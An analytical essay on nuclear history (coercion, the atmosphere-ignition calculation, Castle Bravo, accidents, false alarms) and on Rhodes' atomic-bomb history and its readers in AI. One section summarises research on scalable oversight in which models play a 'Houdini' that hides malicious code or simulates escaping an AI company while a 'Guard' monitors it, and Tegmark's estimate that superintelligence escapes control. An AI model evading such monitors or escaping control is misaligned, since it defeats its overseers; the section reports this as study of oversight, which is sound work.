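The Soviet threat against China in 1969 is less well known. The two countries fought over a border island that March, and Moscow wanted China to return to border talks. In June Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites, but Mao Zedong did not respond. In August Soviet diplomats began asking foreign governments how they would react to a real attack. The director of the CIA told reporters about these enquiries, and the Chinese leadership ordered preparations to evacuate the big cities. On 7 October China agreed to talks.

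Downes and Glaser call this a success because Moscow had demanded talks and got them. Sechser and Fuhrmann call it a feeble one because China then conceded nothing on the border. Both descriptions seem accurate, since the Soviet Union took a serious risk of war and got only a meeting.

### Russia's threats over Ukraine since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Vladimir Putin warned other countries that interfering would bring consequences they had never seen, and three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert. That September he announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions and promised to defend Russian territory by every available means.

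Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine had two aims, and they probably had some success at one of them, deterrence. No NATO country sent troops to fight or tried to close Ukraine's airspace, and Western governments hesitated for months over sending tanks, aircraft and long-range missiles. They held back partly because they feared nuclear escalation, but they also wanted to avoid a conventional war with Russia.

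The threats largely failed as compellence, at least up to the end of 2024. Western governments kept supplying weapons and eventually sent most of the types they had held back. Ukraine did not surrender the annexed regions. It recaptured the city of Kherson in November 2022, six weeks after Russia declared the city Russian territory, and sent troops into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in either case.

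The test gives the expected result here. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, but it was fighting for its existence as a state, like the target defending its heartland. Downes and Glaser warn against relying on this, because they think a Russian leadership facing defeat could make a more credible threat, and Ukraine might then make at least limited concessions.

### Conquest and getting one's way

The biggest change since 1945 is that no country has seriously tried to conquer a nuclear-armed state. During the Second World War, Germany overran France and the Allies overran Germany. Other causes probably contributed to the change, including alliances and the cost of conventional war, but Brodie predicted that the bomb would give this protection, and the last row of the table implies it. An attacker would have to want the other country's territory enough to risk its own cities, and it would be facing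 a government with almost nothing left to lose.

The protection does not extend to everything a nuclear state holds or wants. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, mainly to recover land Israel had occupied in 1967, and Argentina seized the Falklands from Britain in 1982. Tannenwald takes attacks like these as evidence that nuclear deterrence has limits, because the attackers did not expect a nuclear response to a limited war.

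Events have matched Baruch's expectation less well. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it withdrew from Afghanistan in 1989. The United States failed to make the Taliban hand over Osama bin Laden in 2001 and invaded, but the Taliban were back in power when it left twenty years later.

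## Miscalculated tests, accidents and false alarms, 1942–1983

Countries with atomic bombs had to test them, fly them and watch for enemy bombs. Some physicists worried about the first test three years before it took place.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered about eight physicists at Berkeley to work out how a bomb would behave. Teller asked what would happen to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made nearby nuclei fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took a train to tell Arthur Compton, who was on holiday in Michigan. Hans Bethe, the group's expert on fusion, did the calculation. In an interview that Horgan published as *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that he found the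 reaction incredibly unlikely and said he thought Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. The gain comes from fusion. When two nitrogen nuclei turn into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, they release 17.7 million electronvolts, but nuclei repel each other and rarely fuse unless they are extremely hot. The loss comes from electrons. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, which give off X-rays as they swerve past other nuclei, and air is transparent enough to let the X-rays escape. The physicists compared the two rates:

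safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

As long as this ratio is above 1, the reaction dies out.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller made the argument in a secret 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602, which Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Where they were unsure of a number, they chose a dangerous one, assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse about as easily as their size allows and that every fusion releases the full 17.7 million electronvolts. The safety factor still never fell below about 1.6, and reached that only at around 100 billion degrees. A bomb heats the air to a few million degrees. Heating a large enough ball of air to the dangerous temperature would have required more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium to fission completely, compared with the six kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb.

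LA-602 came out a year after the first test, so it can't show exactly what the physicists had on paper beforehand. It could not rule out some more complicated way for the air to burn, and it called for better experiments. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure such reactions, and nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed. For security reasons, nobody directly told the young physicists taking the measurements why the numbers mattered.

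The story became famous through a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck wrote that Compton would go ahead only if the chance of vaporising the earth was below three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe called this nonsense and wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Time reported that he had put it a little less strongly just after the war, when he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Nobody has found a calculation that produces Compton's number, and there probably never was one.

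### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, in a test called Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test's designers expected a yield equivalent to about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but the actual yield was about 15 million.

The mistake was in the fuel, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Only about 40 per cent of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers treated as inert. But a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 as well:

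⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

This reaction makes tritium and gives back a neutron. The extra tritium fused and released more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel.

Radioactive coral dust fell on Rongelap and other inhabited atolls, and the US Navy took about two days to evacuate Rongelap's people. It also fell on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the announced danger zone. One of them died that September. This happened partly because of the wind, and the commanders had gone ahead with the test even though the forecast had worsened overnight.

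Good physicists predicted both that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere and how large Bravo's yield would be, and only the first prediction was right. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord warns against inferring that the earth had a 50 per cent chance of burning, but he does not think this record is good enough to risk everyone's future on. The physicists studying ignition made pessimistic assumptions to test whether the worst case was possible, whereas Bravo's designers wanted a best estimate. The designers also left out a reaction, so being careful about the reactions they had included could not have corrected the error.

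An omission of this kind can matter more than the number a calculation produces. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that estimates of very unlikely disasters have to allow for mistakes in the theory, the model and the arithmetic:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Here "sound" and "flawed" refer to the calculation. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at three in a million, but one such calculation in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster in those cases is 1 per cent. The overall risk is then about 13 in a million, and most of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

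*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, and suggests a one in 10 or one in 100 chance that its safety assessment is wrong. These figures are of little use as an upper limit on the risk, because most errors in a safety assessment don't mean that the danger is real.

### The Compton constant

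In May 2025 the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on AI, called on companies to calculate the probability that a superintelligence would escape human control before they release it. He named this probability the "Compton constant", after the calculation Compton is said to have made for the bomb. Tegmark put it at 90 per cent, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025).

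The term comes from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark wrote with three students. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini". In one game, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard looks for it. They measured how skill at each role rises with general ability. They then imagined a chain in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, so the chance that the chain works is the product of the chances for each check.

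They estimated how often oversight would succeed if the final model were 400 points stronger than the first on the Elo scale used for chess. A chess player with that lead should score about 91 per cent. The estimates were 51.7 per cent in a debate game, where guessing would give 50 per cent, 13.5 per cent in the party game Mafia, 10 per cent in the hidden-code game and 9.4 per cent in a simulated escape from an AI company.

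Three of the four games therefore give failure rates close to Tegmark's 90 per cent. But these are short games between models that researchers told to misbehave, and Engels and his colleagues accept that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. The physicists of 1942 knew how nuclei repel each other and how electrons radiate, so they could put an upper limit on the danger. No equivalent theory exists for superintelligence, and the estimated failure rate depends heavily on which game one picks. The historical figure also varies between sources. The paper gives Compton's odds as three in 100,000, while the Guardian gives one in three million, 90 times smaller.

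*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough numbers. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials either, and urgent decisions have to rest on expert judgement. That is a good reason to listen to the experts' warnings, but a figure like 90 per cent is still not a measurement.

Another use of the ignition story is historically inaccurate. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, added a comment saying that the Manhattan Project had thought it might ignite the atmosphere and ran the test anyway. He feared that a race with China would lead AI developers to take similar risks. But the theorists had ruled out ignition long before the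 test, and Fermi was joking when he took bets on it. James Conant did briefly think it had happened when he saw the flash. Castle Bravo fits Zhao's worry better because it was a test in an arms race, its designers missed something, and the people it hurt had no say in it.

### Accidents with cores and bombs

On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin, a physicist at Los Alamos, was showing colleagues how close a plutonium core could come to a runaway chain reaction. He lowered a beryllium half-shell, which reflects neutrons, over the core and held a gap open with a screwdriver. He had taken out the spacers that would have stopped the shell from closing. The screwdriver slipped, there was a blue flash, and Slotin knocked the shell away with his hand. He died nine days later.

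Slotin had removed the safety spacers. Heat from the reaction expanded the metal, which slowed the reaction almost at once, and the seven other people in the room survived because they were farther away. The same core had killed another physicist, Harry Daghlian, in a similar accident nine months earlier, but people kept doing these experiments by hand. After Slotin's death, Los Alamos switched to remote control.

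Bombs had more safeguards than a bare core, but one event could defeat several of them. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber with a fuel leak broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of nearly 4 million tonnes of TNT. Several of their safety devices relied on signs of a normal release, such as a pin coming out as the bomb left the aircraft, and the break-up produced the same signs. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of its arming sequence before it landed. A switch that the crew controlled from the cockpit was still set to "safe", which prevented an explosion. Searchers found the other bomb's switch in the "armed" position, but that bomb had not completed the earlier arming steps.

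Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, concluded in 1969 that one simple low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. The switch arguably prevented an explosion as intended, but Jones worried that a short circuit in a disintegrating aircraft might have bypassed it.

Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. The ordinary explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. As a safeguard, the designers had arranged the explosives so that a detonation starting at one point would not squeeze the core evenly enough to cause a nuclear explosion.

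### Two incidents on 27 October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The submarine carried one nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. Washington had told Moscow what the charges meant, but the message had not reached the crew. One officer on board later said that Captain Valentin Savitsky thought war had started and ordered the torpedo made ready, and that Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer, helped to calm him. Other accounts differ on how far Savitsky went. The torpedo had no coded lock, and the safeguard that worked was the presence of other officers. Arkhipov was aboard only because he was travelling with the group of submarines.

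The same day, Charles Maultsby, an American pilot collecting air samples near the North Pole in a U-2 spy plane, strayed over the Soviet Union. The northern lights had hidden the stars he was steering by. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters to protect him. Because of the crisis, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, and their pilots could have fired them without anyone else's help. The Soviet and American fighters never met, and Maultsby glided most of the way home.

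Nobody had thought to cancel the flight, and the alert had given individual pilots control of nuclear weapons. The pilots might have shown restraint, but the planes were too far apart for them to need it. Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, lists both incidents among the episodes that could easily have led to nuclear use. That seems fair for the submarine, but several more things would have had to go wrong in the U-2 incident.

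### False alarms in 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the latter without the president on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles, and called off the alert after about six minutes. The barrier between tests and operations had failed, as it did for some AI developers in 2026, but the exercise data had not affected the independent sensors.

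Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when its computers showed five American missiles on their way. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Petrov reported a malfunction instead of an attack, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Nazir and Imtiaz write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union would almost certainly have retaliated if he had followed the rules.

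This probably overstates his part. Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors would have looked for confirmation from ground radars, which would have shown no missiles. But they would have had only minutes to check, and relations with the United States were terrible. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Because Petrov correctly judged the satellite warning to be false, nobody found out how well his superiors' check would have worked.

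### Always and never

A military wants its nuclear weapons to work every time it gives the order and never at any other time. Precautions against one kind of failure tend to make the other more likely. Suppose a switch has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to close when it should, and a 1 in 100 chance of closing when it shouldn't.

| Arrangement | Weapon fails when ordered | Weapon fires without an order |
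|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1% | 1% |
| Two switches, and both must close | about 2% | 0.01% |
| Two switches, and either is enough | 0.01% | about 2% |

Adding a second switch makes one type of failure a hundred times rarer and the other twice as common. That is usually worthwhile, but these figures hold only if the switches fail independently. At Goldsboro, a single accident operated several safety devices at once.

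A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts, and designers put the lock deep enough inside that a thief would have to take the weapon apart to bypass it. The idea gained support after members of Congress toured NATO bases in 1960 and found American bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to stop an unauthorised take-off. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

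The lock eases the trade-off because troops can keep a bomb ready without being able to use it until they receive the code. In a war, however, the code has to reach them, so the risk that a weapon won't work moves from the hardware to communications. The locks did little about accidents, for which weapons designers developed other devices.

Many officers disliked the locks. They feared that a mechanism might jam, or that an attack on Washington would kill the people who had the codes, leaving the forces with weapons they couldn't use. They also resented the suggestion that their troops were untrustworthy. The first two objections were reasonable, since a Soviet first strike would probably have aimed at commanders and communications. The Navy kept the locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War because a submerged crew might not receive a code. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman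 missile officer, said that until 1977 the Air Force had set the launch code for those missiles to eight zeros, but the Air Force denies it.

### Perrow, Sagan and the high-reliability school

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful people are. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and the systems are "tightly coupled", meaning one failure leads to the next too fast for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices can increase the risk by adding parts that interact. For example, engineers added a piece of metal to a reactor near Detroit as a precaution, but in 1966 it came loose, blocked the coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt.

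A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts had a more hopeful view. They studied what scholars call high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous and complicated work but have few disasters. They attributed the low number of disasters to leaders who put safety first, backup systems, constant training, and junior staff with the authority to stop an operation.

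Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the two theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Nuclear forces should have been a good case for the Berkeley group, because nobody doubted how serious a mistake would be and money was plentiful. Sagan found a long list of close calls that the official record had played down. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape simulating an attack from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They took it for a real launch and reported a missile heading for Florida. The military therefore had a warning about mixing tests with operations 17 years before NORAD made a similar mistake. Sagan thinks organisations learn badly from such incidents because the people who would have to report them would also get the blame.

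Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because a believer can always say that the big accident has not happened yet. No accident with a nuclear weapon has ever caused a nuclear explosion, and the Berkeley group could fairly claim that as a success. But the two sides partly measure different things. Single safeguards failed often, as Perrow would expect, and another safeguard stopped each incident in time. Petrov and Arkhipov fit the Berkeley account quite well, because they used their own judgement under pressure, but neither man's service had designed its system around having such a person on duty. The incidents make Sagan's view more convincing, especially on how little organisations learned.

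### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

If the chance of nuclear war is the same each year and we call it *p*, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For the 81 years since 1945, the results are as follows.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Years until the chance of war reaches one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | about 690 |
| 1% | 44% | about 69 |
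| 3% | 8% | about 23 |

The 81 years without nuclear war make a high average yearly risk unlikely. If the risk were 10 per cent a year, the chance of going that long without one would be about one in 5,000, and at any yearly risk above 3.6 per cent it would be less than one in 20. The record is much weaker evidence for distinguishing between lower risks. Someone who initially thought 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent equally likely should now favour 0.1 per cent by only about two to one.

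The risk varied from year to year. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. If the risk was one in three in 1962 and 0.1 per cent in each of the other 80 years, the chance of avoiding war in all 81 years was still 62 per cent. The record is therefore consistent with one very dangerous year among many quiet ones, and we can learn little from the quiet years about the next crisis.

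Engels and colleagues use the same formula for superintelligence. If each attempt to control a new generation had a 10 per cent chance of permanent failure, the chance that developers would still be in control would fall below one half after seven generations, so a 90 per cent success rate would not be good enough.

Near misses provide some evidence about the risk of nuclear war, though people disagree about whether they suggest it is high or low. A long list of false alarms suggests that war was often close. But if none of 20 serious incidents led to war, the average chance that such an incident ends in war is probably below about 14 per cent, because a higher chance would make that record surprising. Both conclusions can be true. A risk of 1 per cent a year is compatible with the record since 1945, and it would give a child born today about an even chance of seeing a nuclear war before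 the age of 70.

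## Richard Rhodes' history of the bomb and its readers in AI, 1986–2026

Many people in AI learned the history of the bomb from *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* by Richard Rhodes, an American journalist and novelist. The book is dated 1986, is about 900 pages long, and won a National Book Award and, in 1988, a Pulitzer Prize.

### The book and Bohr's open world

The book opens with Szilard thinking of the chain reaction as he crosses a London street in 1933. Roughly the first third is a history of nuclear physics, told in the order the physicists worked it out, including their mistakes. The rest follows the American bomb project and its rivals to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and a short epilogue covers the first hydrogen bomb. Rhodes used government files, memoirs and letters, and interviewed surviving physicists. One of them, Luis Alvarez, had read about fission while getting a haircut in Berkeley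 and had run to his laboratory with his hair half cut.

The main argument comes from Niels Bohr. In quantum physics, Bohr used the word "complementarity" for two descriptions that seem to contradict each other but are both needed, such as light as a wave and as particles. He thought about the bomb in a similar way. Its power to destroy whole countries might also end large wars, because a great power could no longer gain anything from one. But governments that could not see what others were building would build bombs out of fear. Bohr therefore wanted an "open world", in which countries could inspect one another's work much as scientists read one another's papers.

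Rhodes told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2023 podcast interview, *Richard Rhodes*, that the countries that worked on the bomb expected it to increase their power, but "what it did was put a limit to national power." His main evidence is annual war deaths, which rose from the eighteenth century to about 15 million in 1943 and have stayed at one or two million since 1945. He told Joseph Walker in another 2023 podcast interview, also titled *Richard Rhodes*, that nothing else explains the change as well as nuclear deterrence.

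The fall in war deaths after 1945 is weak evidence for nuclear deterrence on its own, since deaths also fell after 1918. Stronger evidence is that they have not returned to their earlier level in 81 years, though deterrence is probably not the only cause. Rhodes also argues that the United States accepted defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, because each feared the nuclear-armed countries backing its enemy. That can't explain Britain's restraint over the Falklands, since no nuclear power backed Argentina.

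Rhodes still thinks an open world could get rid of nuclear weapons. Countries would first move their warheads to a building next to the missile silo, then to a site 20 miles away, and so on, until preparing an attack took six months instead of half an hour. Everyone would still know how to build the bomb, and Rhodes thinks this knowledge would be enough to deter a big war. Thomas Schelling objected to such plans in 2009, arguing that in a crisis each country would race to rearm before the others. Inspectors would also need access everywhere, which Stalin refused in 1946.

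Los Alamos had a small version of the open world. General Groves wanted to keep its scientists in separate compartments, as he had done elsewhere, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that the scientists could not solve the problem without talking to one another. Groves agreed and put the whole laboratory behind barbed wire.

### What later historians changed

Isidor Rabi, who had known most of the people in the book, called it "an epic worthy of Milton." Historians have generally admired it as a narrative, and many still recommend it as an introduction. In 1990 the Stanford historian Barton Bernstein used it to discuss the gap between popular and academic writing on the bomb.

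Much of the evidence about spies and the German programme came out after 1986. Rhodes could write about Klaus Fuchs but not about Theodore Hall, whose spying became public only in the mid-1990s. In 1992 the British government released secret recordings of captured German physicists from August 1945. On the night of Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg guessed that a bomb would need about a tonne of uranium-235, and he worked out a much better figure within about a week. In 2002 Niels Bohr's family released his unsent draft letters to Heisenberg, which contradict Heisenberg's story that he visited Copenhagen in 1941 to hint at a joint refusal to build the bomb.

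Alex Wellerstein argued in 2020 that President Truman probably thought Hiroshima was a mainly military target, which would make the decision to bomb it less deliberate than most accounts suggest. Rhodes told Patel that it is a myth that the bombs won the war, and he attributed Japan's surrender mostly to the Soviet invasion of Manchuria. He also said that Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when Germany was defeated in May 1945, but Rotblat had left about five months earlier, so the interviews are not always reliable as history.

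For AI, the most important correction to Rhodes' history concerns the German graphite measurement. Rhodes wrote that Szilard's secrecy kept the Germans from catching Bothe's mistake. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, repeated this story in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) to argue that AI companies should guard their research much more closely. Park and colleagues publicly rejected the story that same year. The Soviet spies at Los Alamos are a much better example for Aschenbrenner's argument.

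### How the book spread through AI companies

Rhodes' book was already popular at Anthropic in the first half of 2023. Roose spent several weeks at the company, which then had 160 employees, reporting *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* (2023) for the New York Times. Some employees compared themselves to Oppenheimer. The month the article appeared, Charlie Warzel wrote in The Atlantic that a generation of AI researchers treated the book like a Bible.

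Patel, who had first heard of the book from people working on AI, told Rhodes that it had become "a cult classic in AI". These readers saw their own field in the book's opening, where only some people take a few scientific hints seriously. In AI, the hints were that a neural network can learn almost anything from examples, and that models improve predictably as developers make them bigger. Someone who believes this can extend the trend and predict human-level AI in a few years, much as a physicist in 1939 could work out what fission might lead to. Patel guessed that these readers thought they were on about page 400, which is roughly 1942 in the story.

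Dario Amodei counts the book among his favourites, recommends it to his staff and has said that he identifies with Szilard. The Information, which visited Rhodes at home in Seattle in the summer of 2026, reported that Anthropic's employee book club had ordered 100 copies and that Rhodes had spoken to the club in San Francisco in late 2025. Rhodes has never met Amodei. The comparison had reached headlines by March 2026, when *Dario Amodei's Oppenheimer Moment*, in the newsletter AI the News That's Fit to Prompt, summarised an article in The Atlantic that linked people's past hopes for nuclear energy to their present hopes for AI.

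These reports show that many people at one leading company, and some elsewhere, have read the book or want to be seen reading it. None of the reports links the book to a particular decision, and its readers may have held the same views before reading it.

### What readers take from it

Boaz Barak read Rhodes' book on holiday in 2023 and wrote about its lessons on the blog Windows on Theory. He was struck by how much the government paid to save time. The project tried three methods at once instead of choosing one, and when copper ran short it borrowed about 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury. After the war, other countries could build the bomb for much less. Barak concluded that the cost of a new technology falls exponentially, so it can go from impossible to inevitable within a few years. He expects the same of AI and doubts that a pause would make much difference in the long run. He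 thinks a pause might even cause several countries or companies to reach the same point at the same time.

But a few years can matter a great deal. Barak thinks the bomb would have arrived several years later without the Manhattan Project. The war with Japan would then almost certainly have ended before anyone had a bomb, and governments could have argued about it in peacetime. Barak accepts that the decisions of whoever develops a technology first have lasting effects, which is a good reason to care about when they develop it.

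Barak also concluded from the hydrogen bomb that any weapon that can be built apparently will be. Rhodes has evidence against this. He told Walker that a Japanese official had estimated that Japan could have a bomb in six months, and that South Korea gave up its attempt in the 1970s when the United States threatened to withdraw its troops. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. After the first had shown that the bomb worked, most of the others that could have built one decided not to, usually because an ally protected them or because they had more to lose than to gain.

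Barak thinks AI is much harder to predict than the bomb was. Physicists could estimate the size of a bomb with pen and paper, and they had a rough idea of whether plutonium would split before anyone had made any. Nobody can calculate what a future AI model will be able to do in the same way. He worries that people rely instead on surveys of experts, which produce percentages that look more scientific than they are.

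Because Rhodes organises the story around gifted people, readers in AI tend to look for themselves among them. Patel compared Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, to Szilard, and a friend who makes AI chips run efficiently to the rare specialists who separated uranium. Nobody seems to compare themselves to the women at Oak Ridge who, as Rhodes told Patel, sat at control panels and kept a needle in the right place without knowing what they were making. By Rhodes' count, about 600,000 people worked on the project over its life. A reader who identifies with Szilard may also expect to have a say in how the technology is used, although Szilard had almost no say in how the bomb was used.

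When Oppenheimer recruited physicists, he could not tell them what they would be building, so he said that it would certainly end the war and might end all war. Rhodes told Patel that this was enough for most of them. He gives Bohr's hopeful idea much of the credit for helping the scientists at Los Alamos cope with what they were doing. The idea may have been partly right, but it also made continuing easier after Germany was out of the race. Some AI developers similarly believe that the technology they fear could also cure most diseases. They could be right too, but they have the same reason to be suspicious of such a convenient belief.

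### What Rhodes thinks of AI

Rhodes sounded alarmed in his interview with Patel. He said AI would be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy" and that people had no idea what was coming. He wanted laws to govern it and thought the laws on nuclear weapons had achieved something. But he did not think the Manhattan Project was a good model for other problems. Its scientists already had the basic physics when they started, so most of the work was engineering. The government ran the project in secret, and no start-ups were trying to build the bomb.

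When Walker asked Rhodes where the analogy with AI held, he talked about moral panic instead. People had once feared that novels would corrupt young women and that comic books would make children violent, and he expected the fear of AI to settle down in the same way. He did worry that people would lose the ability to tell real things from artificial ones, which he thought would be hard to live with for a century or two. He scorned AI executives who went to Washington to ask for regulation, imagining them begging senators to save them from themselves while adding, "But by the way, don't make me shut down."

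By 2026 moral panic had become Rhodes's main point. He told The Information that he watched the AI wave with déjà vu. Preachers in seventeenth-century Britain had called coal the "devil's excrement", he said, and people had protested against the car. Each time, society slowly surrounded the new technology with laws and customs until it became an ordinary part of human life. He had told Anthropic's book club much the same. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Rhodes, at 89, was writing a comic novel in which stupid robots take over the world and bright children are the only people left.

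The history of moral panics shows that fear of a technology does not prove that it is dangerous, but it has problems as a forecast. Rhodes picked mostly technologies that turned out to be tolerable. Coal is an odd choice, because its smoke killed a great many people and Rhodes himself, in the Walker interview, described the global heating it helped to cause as one of the world's two big problems. He also left out the bomb, which is the comparison his readers make. He does not think that fear of nuclear weapons is a panic. He told Walker that the world had come through about 13 near-misses by "dumb luck", and told Patel that the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in the next 50 years is probably above 10 per cent.

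His confidence seems to come from his later work on the history of energy. He often cites Cesare Marchetti, an Italian physicist who found that a new source of energy takes about 50 years to reach a tenth of the market and another 50 to reach half. A society with a century to get used to a technology can make rules for it along the way. But Marchetti's figures describe fuels that need mines, pipelines and power stations. Software spreads much faster, and the bomb destroyed a city less than seven years after the idea for it appeared in a physics journal.

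A biologist also reassured him that nature had already tried all the worst diseases, so a laboratory was very unlikely to make anything worse. Patel answered that AI models could now search through billions of variants of a protein. Patel's argument seems better, because evolution favours germs that spread well rather than the deadliest ones.

Rhodes and his admirers at Anthropic disagree about how worried to be and about who will determine how AI turns out. Many of the admirers think a small group of people is making the decisive choices now. Rhodes once thought something similar about the bomb, and he still marvels at how often a single person has changed the course of events, but he expects society as a whole to determine how AI turns out over several generations. They also disagree about rivals. Rhodes took from Bohr the lesson that a country can't make itself safe by staying ahead, whereas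 Amodei wants to keep powerful chips from China.

### Whether the sequels are more useful

Rhodes wrote three more books about nuclear weapons. *Dark Sun* (1995) covers Soviet espionage and the hydrogen bomb, *Arsenals of Folly* (2007) covers the arms race and the negotiations that helped end it, and *The Twilight of the Bombs* (2010) covers the years after the Cold War. Some readers who work on AI policy recommend *Dark Sun* over the first volume. Barak read *Dark Sun* next because he wanted to know why anyone had built a weapon a thousand times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb.

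They reason that AI is past the stage the first book describes. In 1942 nobody knew whether the bomb would work. In *Dark Sun* the technology exists, the United States is making it far more powerful while racing a communist rival, secrets are leaking, and a shortage of computing power is delaying the design. Each has a fairly close equivalent in AI.

In the book's account, the Soviet Union obtained American information and technology both by spying and legally, so tighter security at the laboratories would have stopped only part of the flow. A physicist who joined the Soviet intelligence service's atomic department after the war found about 10,000 pages of stolen reports in its safes. According to a story from inside the Soviet programme, Igor Kurchatov would check his theorists' results against the stolen papers and, if they didn't match, tell them to work more and come again. The United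 States also sent the Soviet Union some $11 billion in goods and services under its wartime aid programme, including whole factories with their drawings and manuals, and the Soviet Union lawfully acquired hundreds of thousands of American patents. An American officer at an airfield in Montana said he had seen uranium compounds and suitcases full of documents go through as well, although other officials disputed much of his account.

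*Dark Sun* also gives a good account of how fear of a rival can exceed the evidence. In early 1950 Herbert Loper, an American general, assumed the worst about the Soviet programme at every step and concluded that the Soviet Union might have as many bombs as the United States and might already be producing hydrogen bombs. At the end of that year the Soviet Union had five atomic bombs, the United States had 298, and neither had a hydrogen bomb.

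Proposals to pause AI have a precedent in the spring of 1952, when Vannevar Bush asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson to postpone the first full test of a hydrogen device, which was due three days before a presidential election. Bush thought that an agreement not to test such weapons was the only kind the Soviet Union might accept, because each side could detect the other's explosions without inspectors. He believed the chance would be gone once the United States had tested. The government went ahead. Nobody knows whether Stalin would have agreed, but the United States would have given up little by trying. Supporters of an AI pause would need to find something as easy to detect as a hydrogen bomb explosion.

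The case for *Arsenals of Folly* is weaker, since most of the book concerns weapons that had been around for decades. Its most useful argument is that countries built so many bombs partly for domestic reasons. Rhodes gave Walker the example of the US Air Force, which chose the targets. More targets meant more bombs, more bombs meant more bombers, and by the early 1950s the Air Force had 47 per cent of the defence budget. If AI companies or ministries have similar reasons to keep building, an agreement with China would not remove those reasons.

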